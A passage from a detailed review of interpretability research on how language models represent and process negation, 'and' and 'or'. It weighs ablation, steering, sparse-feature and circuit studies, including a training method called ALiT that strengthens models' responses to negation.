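These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the layer using the same prompts they used to report accuracy. This choice is unlikely to explain the gains of 15 to 21 points in four of the models, but it could account for more of the 8-point gains in the two Qwen models. Even at the best layer, about a third of negated prompts still produced wrong answers.

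Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer at which the ablation worked best. The late attention layers therefore add little that the model needs when "frog" is the right answer, and they do harm when it is wrong. Reading the answer from an intermediate layer with the logit lens helped less in every model. In Llama-3.1 it worked best at layer 30 of 32, where accuracy reached only 53.6 per cent. This may be because stopping earlier also skips the MLPs that seem to turn a representation such as "solid" into an answer such as "silver", while stopping so late leaves most of the harmful attention in place.

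Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut attention heads", which respond to associations such as the one between frogs and amphibians and ignore "not". The ablation disables whole attention layers, so it doesn't identify individual heads or show which words they attend to. The heads responsible may retrieve facts in any prompt and not be specific to negation failures.

In a related task, late attention had the opposite effect. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. In the last layers, attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the MLPs raised it. Among prompts where the model would otherwise have given the word at least 80 per cent of the time, the final MLP added 12.4 points to the word's score and attention subtracted 0.8 when the model failed, compared with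 9.7 and 1.2 when it succeeded. The heads attended to the instruction in nearly the same way in both groups. Qwen2.5 is also the model that gained least from the attention sink, so what pushes a model towards the wrong answer may differ between model families. The tasks also differ, since "Do not use the word 'Paris'" puts the forbidden answer itself into the prompt. *Don't Think of the White Bear* attributes at least 80 per cent of the resulting increase in the forbidden word's probability to 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers.

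### When models repeat the original answer

Yoon and colleagues let models answer freely and counted how often negation changed a previously correct answer. Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer least often, in 28.9 per cent of cases, and Gemma 3-27B most often, in 62.6 per cent. Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, where the 4B model changed 39.1 per cent of its answers and the 12B model 47.4 per cent.

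Two commercial models were within the same range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60.3 per cent. Yoon and colleagues could measure only the behaviour of these two models, so it is unknown whether the mechanisms they found in Gemma also operate in them. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

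Some of the repetition may occur because models treat "not" as a slip when the question is odd, as when a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" When Yoon and colleagues had a language model screen the questions, they told it to judge grammar and clarity and to ignore whether anyone would ask such a question. The answer-change rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would misread a negation in ordinary use, where the context usually makes the purpose of "not" clear.

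Across the six open models, models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it, measured by the average log probability of the answer's tokens. This relationship varied in strength between models. Rana found a similar pattern with forbidden words. Qwen used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20 per cent, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 80 per cent.

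Models were also less likely to change their original answer when it was their default, the answer they gave most often to negated questions of that type. This held in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and question set.

### A correction that is present but too weak

Yoon and colleagues compared Gemma 3-12B's successes and failures on 1,272 negated factual prompts. Under negation, the attention that head 13 in layer 31 pays to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in the successes, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in the failures. Differences between the questions don't fully explain this gap. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some wordings of the negation and failed with others, and attention to words such as "Spain" was still 8.5 per cent in the successes and 16.2 per cent in the failures.

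The head is therefore a good indicator of failure but probably not a major cause, since its attention to these words accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total effect on the model's preference. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar result for sign errors in mathematics. Removing the attention head that appeared to contribute most to the wrong sign in a Phi model had almost no effect.

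Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the changes that negation normally causes, using 606 prompts on which Gemma 3-12B had repeated its answer:

| Change made in the failed run | Still gives the original answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove what five heads take from words such as "Spain" | 94.9% |
| Double the effect of negation on 256 neurons | 58.6% |
| Both | 57.6% |

Changing random heads and neurons in the same layers left the original answer in place about 98 per cent of the time. The combined change also worked in the other three models, where 54 to 67 per cent of the repeated answers stayed the same. So in many failures the components that change the answer are active, and amplifying them is enough to change it. Nearly all of this effect comes from the neurons, while the heads that feature in the diagnosis contribute little. The measure also counts any change from the original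 answer as a rescue, whether or not the new answer is suitable. In successful cases, doubling the neurons' response had made both the original and the new answer less likely, so some of the rescued prompts may have produced poor answers.

Yoon and colleagues propose that the correction fails when the original answer has too much support. If that support came through the heads they identified, those heads should contribute more to the original answer in failures. They tested this by removing what the heads take from the answer words in the plain question. The log probability of the original answer fell by 0.084 in cases that later succeeded and by 0.047 in those that failed, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the four models showed stronger support in failures, and in Gemma 3-4B it was clearly weaker, at 0.276 in failures and 1.187 in successes. Confidence and repetition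 are linked, but the extra support for a confident answer must come from elsewhere, such as other heads or the MLPs.

Yoon and colleagues present their diagnosis as different from the shortcut account because it places the weakness in the negation mechanism itself rather than in a competing process. The two accounts may overlap. If a head retrieves "Madrid" whenever it finds "capital" and "Spain", a researcher who switched it off would see a shortcut, while one who tracked its attention would see incomplete suppression. Disabling all late attention helped Llama and Mistral considerably, whereas removing the contributions of five heads corrected only about 5 per cent of Gemma's failures. If the two results describe the same process, it must involve many more than five heads.

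### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training objective, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already makes to the model's scores and exaggerates it until another answer wins. Let s(plain) and s(negated) be the scores of all tokens at the start of the answer, taken from a frozen copy of the model. The target scores are

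target(β) = s(plain) + β · [s(negated) − s(plain)], with β ≥ 1

At β = 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. The method chooses the smallest β at which some other token beats the original answer by α·m, where m is the original answer's lead over its nearest rival in the plain question. Yoon and colleagues set α to 1, so a model that preferred "Madrid" by 4 points has to end up preferring something else by at least 4. With invented scores:

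| Token | Plain question | Negated question | Target (β ≈ 2.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 14 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Paris | 10 | 11 | 12.7 |
| Rome | 9 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Here the model registers the negation but still answers "Madrid". The target moves each score further in the direction it was already going, until "Paris" leads by 4. If the original lead of "Madrid" had been small, the existing change might have been enough, and β would have stayed at 1.

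Training then minimises

loss = KL(p_model(negated) ‖ p_target) + λ · L_orig

The first term measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the target, and L_orig penalises any change in its answers to plain questions. The researchers set λ to 4 and capped β at 20. If negation moves the scores in a direction that can never produce the required lead, the target is the model's existing response, so the method doesn't correct it.

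Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. On new PopQA questions, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1 to 96.6 per cent. They also compared ALiT with three standard methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model an answer borrowed from another question of the same type, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer such an answer to the original. These are the results on the five question sets that they did not use for training:

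| Method | Answer changed | New answer of the right category | Diversity of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one, and general ability is an average over four standard benchmarks. Unlikelihood training and DPO teach the model to avoid "Madrid", but nearly half of its new answers are the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the question asks for one. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of cases with a new answer of the right kind. This is 83 per cent for ALiT and 86 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, so ALiT's advantage over fine-tuning is mainly in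 diversity.

Diversity matters because a model that always gives the same answer under negation fails whenever that answer is the one to avoid. When the original answer was also the model's usual answer under negation, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the share to 40.2 per cent in these cases, and from 53.2 to 67.1 per cent in the rest. ALiT's results for the two groups are hard to reconcile with its overall rates of 85.0 and 96.6 per cent, since an average can't be higher than both of its parts. The direction of the comparison may hold, but its size is uncertain.

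### How far a successful repair confirms the diagnosis

ALiT's success supports part of the diagnosis, that negation usually shifts the model's output in the right direction but too weakly. If the shifts had been in arbitrary directions, exaggerating them would have produced unsuitable answers. But the objective uses only the model's output scores, not head 13, the 256 neurons or the route that "not" takes through the prompt. Someone who knew only that models are sensitive to negation and often wrong could have designed it. None of the baselines used the same exaggeration with a fixed margin, so we can't tell from the comparison whether adjusting for confidence made the difference.

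Even if a repair targeted particular components, its success would be limited evidence that they cause the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best place to intervene. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with the truthfulness of Alpaca-7B's answers. They used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, and a standard steering method worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the whole model, yet none of the five stood out in the probes. ALiT is even less specific, because it trains small additions to the attention and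 MLP weights throughout the network.

Comparing the mechanism before and after training would be more informative. If ALiT strengthens the process Yoon and colleagues describe, head 13 should lose more of its attention to "Spain" in the trained model, and the selected neurons should respond more strongly to "not". Training may instead have created a new mechanism that produces the same answers. Yoon and colleagues don't report this comparison, but researchers have made similar ones for other tasks. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that GPT-2 Small compared years using much the same components before and after fine-tuning on that task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked such components across ten checkpoints of fine-tuning on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks.

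A complete account should also predict which negated questions the model gets wrong, and what it answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to circuits, small sets of components meant to explain a behaviour. They mainly tested GPT-2 Small on choosing which of two people in a sentence receives something. When they replaced the rest of the network's activations with averages, four circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11 to 42 per cent of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted heads to one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14 to 75 per cent and barely affected the correct cases. Yoon and colleagues selected their heads and neurons mainly using negations the model handled correctly. To test whether those components also explain the failures, one could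 keep only them and check whether the reduced model still answers "Madrid" to the same questions.

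## Whether there is one representation of negation or many

A network could contain a detector for the word "not", a general marker that responds to negation in any wording, or an operator that changes the representation of whatever is negated. Asher and Bhar make a similar distinction in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, where they propose treating negation as an operation on a model's internal representations rather than as another element of them.

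| Test | Example | Detector for "not" | General marker | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another negator | The whale fails to qualify as a fish. | inactive | active | reverses "qualifies as a fish" |
| "Not" without negation | Why not visit Spain? | active | inactive | reverses nothing |
| Another language | La porte n'est pas ouverte. | inactive | active | reverses "ouverte" |
| Double negation | It is not true that the door is not open. | active twice | active twice | restores "the door is open" |
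| Scope | The dog that is not barking is brown. | active | active | reverses "barking" but not "brown" |

Only tests of double negation and scope can distinguish a general marker of negation from an operator. Tests with invented words instead prevent a model from relying on prior knowledge. To answer "No wug is a dax. Fep is a wug. Is Fep a dax?" correctly, the model has to use the sentences themselves.

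### Features that respond to several negators

Tariq, Cong and colleagues combined invented words with a range of negators in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on synthetic logic tasks, and they concluded that it relies on which words a text contains and has no abstract representation of negation. They then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split the activations of Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from Google, into features. A small set of features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-".

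Tariq and colleagues report that intervening on these features inverted the model's "logical state", which presumably means that the model treated negated statements as affirmative, or the reverse. The abstract gives no sample sizes or success rate for the inversion, so its reliability is unknown. Removing features in earlier layers weakened the later ones by about 40 per cent. The rest of the later activity survived either because it came by another route or because other components compensated.

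The study calls the features "generalized semantic operators" because they respond to such different negators. This is good evidence that they don't detect just one word, but a general marker of negation would respond in the same way. Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, lists one from the same layer of the same model with the automatic label "not, no, never, cannot". There is no evidence that this feature is among those in the study, but it illustrates how a single feature can cover a list of negation words. The response to "un-" is harder to explain by a list, because the same letters begin "uncle" and "under". If the features stay inactive on those words, they track meaning rather than spelling.

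The invented words make it unlikely that world knowledge produced the result. They don't rule out a marker, since the negation words in such a dataset are still ordinary English.

### Attention heads in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues described a compact circuit for negation in GPT-2 Small, the model in which Tariq and colleagues found no such abstraction. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the circuit study measured sensitivity to negation words. For each of its 12,000 pairs of sentences, Al Mofael and colleagues calculated a Negation Effect Score,

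NES = log P(t | affirmative sentence) − log P(t | negated sentence)

where t is the same target word in both cases. They treat a negative score as success and a positive one as failure. This makes sense only if t is a word that negation ought to make more likely. After "The capital of France is", the obvious target is "Paris", which negation ought to make less likely.

Their sentences about capitals had an average score of 2.04, and every score was positive, so negation typically divided the target's probability by about 7.7. Al Mofael and colleagues count this as a failure rate of 100 per cent. If the targets were the true capitals, which the paper doesn't specify, GPT-2 Small responded correctly every time. The average varied between the eight sentence templates, from 3.76 for sentences about what people like to −2.26 for sentences about the vehicles they drive.

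The researchers used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", to find the responsible heads. They copied activations from the affirmative run into the negated one and ranked the heads by how much the score changed. The largest effects were in layers 4 and 5, especially in head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4. On 402 held-out pairs, setting the top heads to zero in the negated run raised the score for "can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never". Removing random heads had little effect.

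The rise in the score means that the target became even less likely after negation, but Al Mofael and colleagues interpret it as a loss of sensitivity to negation. If the targets fit the affirmative sentence, the heads had been supporting the affirmative answer, and removing them helped the model handle "not" correctly. The researchers suggest something similar when they discuss their results on other data. Their "rescue" experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right. It inserted activations from the affirmative sentence, which should have made the two runs more alike and moved the score towards zero, but the score rose further.

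The heads matter for several wordings, but the researchers selected them using examples of all five, so the test included no new wording. When they ranked heads for each wording separately, the lists overlapped more for close variants such as "does not" and "doesn't". This suggests that the model uses only some of the same components for different wordings. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, removing the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. The drop from removal was in the opposite direction to the main result and amounted to less than 1 per cent of the target's probability.

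GPT-2 Small can contain heads that respond to negation words and still lack a general negation operation. A model can learn that "not" usually makes the obvious next word less likely without being able to work out what follows from "No wug is a dax". GPT-2 Small also has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature at layer 7 that Neuronpedia labels "phrases indicating negation or contradiction".

### One direction in eight languages

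The most extensive test across wordings uses translation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and averaged the difference between the activations at the verb or adjective. They then added this average difference to the activations at every token of a new affirmative sentence, or subtracted it from those of a negated one, and had the model translate the sentence. They counted an intervention as successful only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content.

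A vector from English sentences added negation in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and source language, and removed it in 77 to 99 per cent. Random vectors of the same length never added negation, and removed it in at most 8 per cent of cases. In three models, the researchers also tested the English vector on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which had not been used to choose it. It succeeded in at least 85 per cent of cases in each language.

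Single SAE features worked nearly as well, although they respond to different things:

| Model and layer | Where the feature is most active | English: negation added / removed | Vietnamese: negation added / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B, layer 4 | negation words | 96.0% / 91.0% | 91.0% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | negation words and later tokens | 97.0% / 95.0% | 93.0% / 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, layer 13 | other tokens in negated sentences | 83.8% / 91.0% | 72.0% / 57.1% |

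The Gemma feature marks the negation words themselves. It was active on "not", on the Vietnamese "không" and on both parts of the French "ne … pas". Nguyen and colleagues say that the Llama feature responds mainly to the negated verb or adjective, but in English it was most often active on the full stop, and in French on "pas". It hardly responded to Vietnamese sentences, yet adding its direction still negated most of them. A feature's ability to change the output therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on it when processing the same language normally.

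The languages share much of the representation, but not all of it. After the researchers corrected for one abnormally large entry in the Gemma vectors, the cosine similarity between languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. In Gemma 3-4B, that entry had raised the average similarity from 0.64 to 0.96, although removing it barely changed how well the interventions worked. At a similarity of 0.64, one vector accounts for only about 41 per cent of the other's squared length.

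The interventions were also stronger than natural negation. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the average difference by 2, 4 or 6, without testing it at its original size, and kept the best setting. At layer 4 of Gemma 3-4B, doubling the difference added negation to only 9.2 per cent of English sentences, while multiplying it by 4 added negation to 96.9 per cent.

Translation requires a model to carry negation from one language to another, but not to apply it. A model can translate "Paris is not in France" without knowing where Paris is. The results are strong evidence that the model uses a shared marker for negation, but they give little information about how it applies negation.

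Nguyen and colleagues report an effect beyond explicit negation words. In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence using a word such as "unwilling" or "dissatisfied", and subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 30 of them. However, the intervention acted on the Chinese sentences, which all contained the ordinary negation word "不", and the words like "unwilling" appeared only in the translations. They leave negative prefixes and words like "fail" in the source text to future work.

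### Double negation and scope

None of these studies tests how a model internally handles double negation or the scope of negation, and apparently no other interpretability study has either. Al Mofael and colleagues name both as future work. Nguyen and colleagues used single-clause sentences with one negator for their main dataset, and removed sentences with ambiguous scope from their second.

*Thunder-NUBench* (2025) tests whether models can handle the scope of negation by asking them to choose the correct negation of a whole sentence from four options. One of the wrong options negates only part of the sentence, and the others are a contradiction and a paraphrase. A model that only detected negation would have difficulty telling the correct answer from the partial negation. High accuracy would show that a model can handle scope, but not how it does so.

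Existing methods could be adapted to test whether the position of a negation marker inside the model determines its scope. Nguyen and colleagues added the vector only to the tokens of the main clause in their second dataset, which has longer sentences. If position determines scope, adding the vector to a subordinate clause instead should negate that clause. For example, the translation of "The dog that is barking is brown" should negate either "barking" or "brown", depending on which clause received the vector.

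For double negation, researchers could probe sentences with no, one and two negations. A marker of negation should be at least as strong with two negations as with one. A variable that records whether the negations cancel should have the same value with two negations as with none. The model might also form no such variable and instead reverse the truth value twice, in different layers. Researchers would have evidence for this if they found the truth value of the inner clause in earlier layers and that of the whole sentence in later ones.

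### Opposites as a replaceable operation

Researchers have identified separate features for the antonym operation and its input in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. When the model completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French or Chinese, one group of features represents the request for an antonym, another represents smallness, and a third represents the language of the text. Together they lead to "large", "grand" or "大".

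Researchers changed each group of features separately. When they suppressed the antonym features at the final token and added features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in that language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer.

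This is close to what an interchange test of negation would need, because the operation changes while its input stays the same. The antonym features also don't just mark a particular word, since the same ones work in three languages. But the synonym features had to be about six times as active as normal, though the answer began to change at about four times. Of 27 shared features, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for each language. The method also can't trace how the antonym features seem to change where attention heads attend.

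The features for synonyms and antonyms have opposed effects but don't point in opposite directions, so subtracting one is not the same as adding the other. If negation is similar, subtracting a "negation direction" may damage the representation of the negated sentence without producing a proper affirmative one.

The antonym circuit can't simply be treated as a circuit for negation, because "not" gives a word's complement rather than its opposite, and it can negate many words that have no antonym, such as "amphibian". But the circuit does make it plausible that a language model can store an operation separately from the things it applies to.

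### Neurons, heads, directions and features

These studies look for negation in different units, which affects what they can find. Attention heads and MLP neurons perform the computation, and a direction or an SAE feature in the residual stream can only represent its results.

For several years, many researchers preferred to study features rather than single neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores many concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the field misread the early evidence, and that much of the apparent disorder in a well-known image model came from the model's architecture and weak tools. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have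 one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Two companion studies from Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, summarise the first study as finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. In their own tests, neurons were about as good at steering a model as vectors trained to do so, but usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Christopher Potts of Stanford University doubted the broader claim, telling MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch.

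An operation may be hard to interpret even if most of the neurons that perform it are easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A negation could therefore depend on thousands of neurons that are each easy to interpret.

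Comparisons between units also need suitable controls. In Gemma 3-4B, Yoon and colleagues restored components of the negated run to their values in the plain question. Restoring five selected heads moved the model's preference 29.5 per cent of the way back, and restoring 256 selected neurons moved it 22.0 per cent. Random sets of heads moved it 12.0 per cent and random sets of neurons −0.3 per cent, so the selected neurons had the more specific effect, although the selected heads had the larger one.

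## Conjunction and disjunction

"Not" cannot work by adding a fixed amount to an answer's score, but "and" and "or" can. Suppose a model counts how many of two facts are true, subtracts 1.5 for "and" or 0.5 for "or", and answers yes if the result is positive:

| True facts | "A and B" | "A or B" | Exactly one of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, yes | 1.5, yes | no |
| 1 | −0.5, no | 0.5, yes | yes |
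| 0 | −1.5, no | −0.5, no | no |

Replacing "and" with "or" always adds 1. The model has to find the two facts that the connective joins, but the connective's effect need not depend on what they are. The last column shows the exclusive "or", which no threshold can produce because the answer is yes only in the middle row, where exactly one fact is true.

A probe for "A and B" can succeed even if the model has never computed the conjunction. If the activations contain A and B as separate directions, a linear probe can add them and set its own threshold. Bao and colleagues found that truth probes transfer to compound sentences, both those with "and" and those with "or", and this may have a similar explanation. Each test compares sentences with the same connective, so a score that counted the true parts would rank every true sentence above every false one. A stricter test would mix "and" with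 "or" and use only sentences with one true part and one false part.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements were most accurate at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B when tested on simple statements, and at layer 16 when tested on fourteen new datasets. The paper suggests that the model needs the extra layers to parse "and" and "or". But the new datasets also included open-domain facts, which could have caused the delay.

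To test whether a model uses the connective, a researcher has to join a true statement and a false one, then swap only "and" for "or", so that the correct answer changes.

### Heads that respond to the connective

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, made this swap in Gemma-2-27B. Their prompts contain a rule such as "P or Q implies R", an unrelated second rule, and a list of facts. After several worked examples, the model has to state whether R is true, beginning with the fact that settles the question. When P is true and Q is false, the answer should begin with "P" if the rule uses "P or Q", because one true fact makes the condition true, and with "Q" if it uses "P and Q", because one false fact makes the condition false.

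The researchers replaced each attention head's output, from the question onwards, with its output on the prompt with the other connective, and measured the change in the logit difference between "P" and "Q". Many of the heads with an effect belonged to the circuit that finds the relevant rule and selects a fact in any problem of this kind. Heads 13 and 31 in layer 23 instead attended to the word "and" or "or" in the rule that the question was about, and they had the strongest direct effects on the heads that select the answer. Head 16 in layer 20 and head 13 in layer 22 also attended to the connective, and both strongly affected the two heads in layer 23.

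These four "logical-operator heads" are the best evidence so far that a large pretrained model has components that respond to "and" and "or". Hong and colleagues call the effects strong but show them only in plots, with no numbers in the text, so it is hard to say how much of the model's choice depends on these heads. They also say they analyzed this model less exhaustively than the two smaller ones because of the computation required.

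It is also unclear what the heads in layer 23 pass on. They attend to the relevant facts as well as to the connective, so their output could carry the connective itself or the fact that the model has already chosen. In the experiment these always changed together. An interchange intervention could separate them by taking the head outputs from a prompt with different facts:

| Prompt | Connective | P | Q | Fact cited first |
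|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | and | true | false | Q |
| Source | or | false | true | Q |
| Base after the swap, if the heads carry the connective | or | true | false | P |
| Base after the swap, if the heads carry the chosen fact | and | true | false | Q |

The correct answer to both original prompts is "Q", so a change to "P" would show that the heads had transferred the connective and that later components had applied it to the facts of the base prompt.

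Hong and colleagues' comparison across model sizes is limited because they studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B only on "or", as both models were less accurate with "and". They say that the 27B model has logical-operator heads that don't seem to exist, or to matter much, in the 9B model. But every 9B prompt contained the same connective, so a head that only read the connective would have had nearly the same output in both runs, and patching could not have revealed it.

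### Eleven logical rules

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the widest study of propositional reasoning in pretrained models, has the same gap. Its prompts cover eleven kinds of logical rule, including double negation, distributivity and De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "not one or not the other"). Each prompt gives some facts, such as "A is True" and "B is False", and an expression to evaluate as true or false, such as "(¬A or ¬B)", where ¬ means "not". Harder prompts require an intermediate result first. The dataset contains 20,000 pairs of prompts with the facts before the expression and 20,000 with the expression first.

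The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. With the facts first, the two Qwen models got both right on about 75 per cent of pairs, Llama on 38 per cent and Mistral on 35 per cent. Guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time, so lucky guesses may make up a substantial part of the Llama and Mistral data.

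In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the activations in one part of the prompt with the average over the whole prompt, layer by layer. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers. Some of this follows from the architecture, because information has to move towards the end of the prompt before the model can answer. But the facts still mattered earliest when the expression came before them, so the order of processing doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

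Chen and colleagues then patched single tokens. The effects were concentrated on the last token of each segment: the truth value at the end of a fact, and the final tokens of the expression and the question. Patching tokens such as "and" and "or" had almost no effect.

In nearly all pairs, the two prompts differ in a fact and contain the same connective, so patching can't test whether the model uses it. The expression changes in only 192 of the 20,000 pairs, where no change to the facts would have changed the answer. When the expression comes before the facts, the effect at "or" must be exactly zero, as Chen and colleagues point out for the last token of the expression. When the facts come first, a small effect at "or" shows only that little information about the facts passes through that word.

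The ablation experiment can't fill this gap, because removing the expression removes the variable names, brackets and negations along with the connective.

The study also found that models rely on the facts for longer when the task is harder. The researchers restored late-layer activations at the facts' truth values and compared the effect with the model's error rate on each kind of problem. The average correlation across the eight combinations of model and prompt order was 0.449 (p = 0.0004), so difficulty accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation. The researchers suggest that a model goes back to the facts when it cannot compress them in a single pass, but rules also differ in length and structure, which could affect both measures.

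Finally, they sorted attention heads into three groups. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to commas. Transmission heads, mostly in the middle, move information within a segment. Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend back to "True" and "False". The table gives the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one in Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, after the researchers replaced the output of the most important heads in each group with its average:

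| Heads replaced | 8 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Random heads outside the groups | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

All three groups matter far more than random heads in this model. Chen and colleagues say fact-retrieval heads are at least as important as transmission heads no matter how many are removed, but that isn't true here for eight heads. The results for the other families are less clear. Llama's accuracy was only 60.2 per cent before any ablation, and replacing eight heads from either of two groups, or from all three combined, lowered it to 55.2 per cent. In Mistral, replacing random heads also seriously harmed performance.

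The study groups heads by how much they attend to facts, to boundaries and to other tokens in their own segment. It has no category for heads that attend to "and" or "or", so it couldn't have identified any like those in Gemma-2-27B.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where the Boolean step happens. Their experiments show in which layers the MLPs matter, but not whether the MLPs store the facts, apply the rule or combine truth values into an answer. The step might not need MLPs. Hong and colleagues found that patching most MLPs in Gemma-2-9B had less than a tenth of the maximum effect, although their experiment changed the question and kept the connective fixed.

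### Boundary checks in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the inputs to a conjunction in Alpaca, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA. They asked Alpaca whether a given price fell within a given range, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. A simple algorithm for this task checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "Yes" if both are true.

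The researchers used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and compared this algorithm with three others:

| Variables in the hypothesised algorithm | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Above the lower limit; below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 |

The two checks appeared in layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the final token. At the first location, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. IIA stayed at 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In a LLaMA model with random weights, DAS found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, but their IIA fell to zero under all such prompt changes.

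This is good evidence that Alpaca represents the two comparisons, but weaker evidence about the conjunction, because the task never changes how they combine. No price can be both below the lower limit and above the upper one, so at least one comparison is always true. On ordinary inputs, "both are true" therefore gives the same answers as "both have the same truth value", which is the negation of exclusive "or".

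An intervention can create the missing case, where both checks are false, by copying the lower-limit check from a prompt whose price is too low into a prompt whose price is too high. Conjunction then predicts "No", and the rival rule predicts "Yes". An average IIA over all interventions doesn't show how often Alpaca gave the right answer in this case. Asking whether a price is below one limit or above the other would test whether the model can combine the same two checks in a different way.

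### Small transformers trained on Boolean tasks

Researchers can examine the Boolean step more closely in small networks trained on logic. Many of these networks compute one fixed formula, so they implement a conjunction without processing the word "and".

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c each depend on whether two particular tokens match. The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" gives the same answers, and the training data contained only inputs and answers, so the network could have learned either formula.

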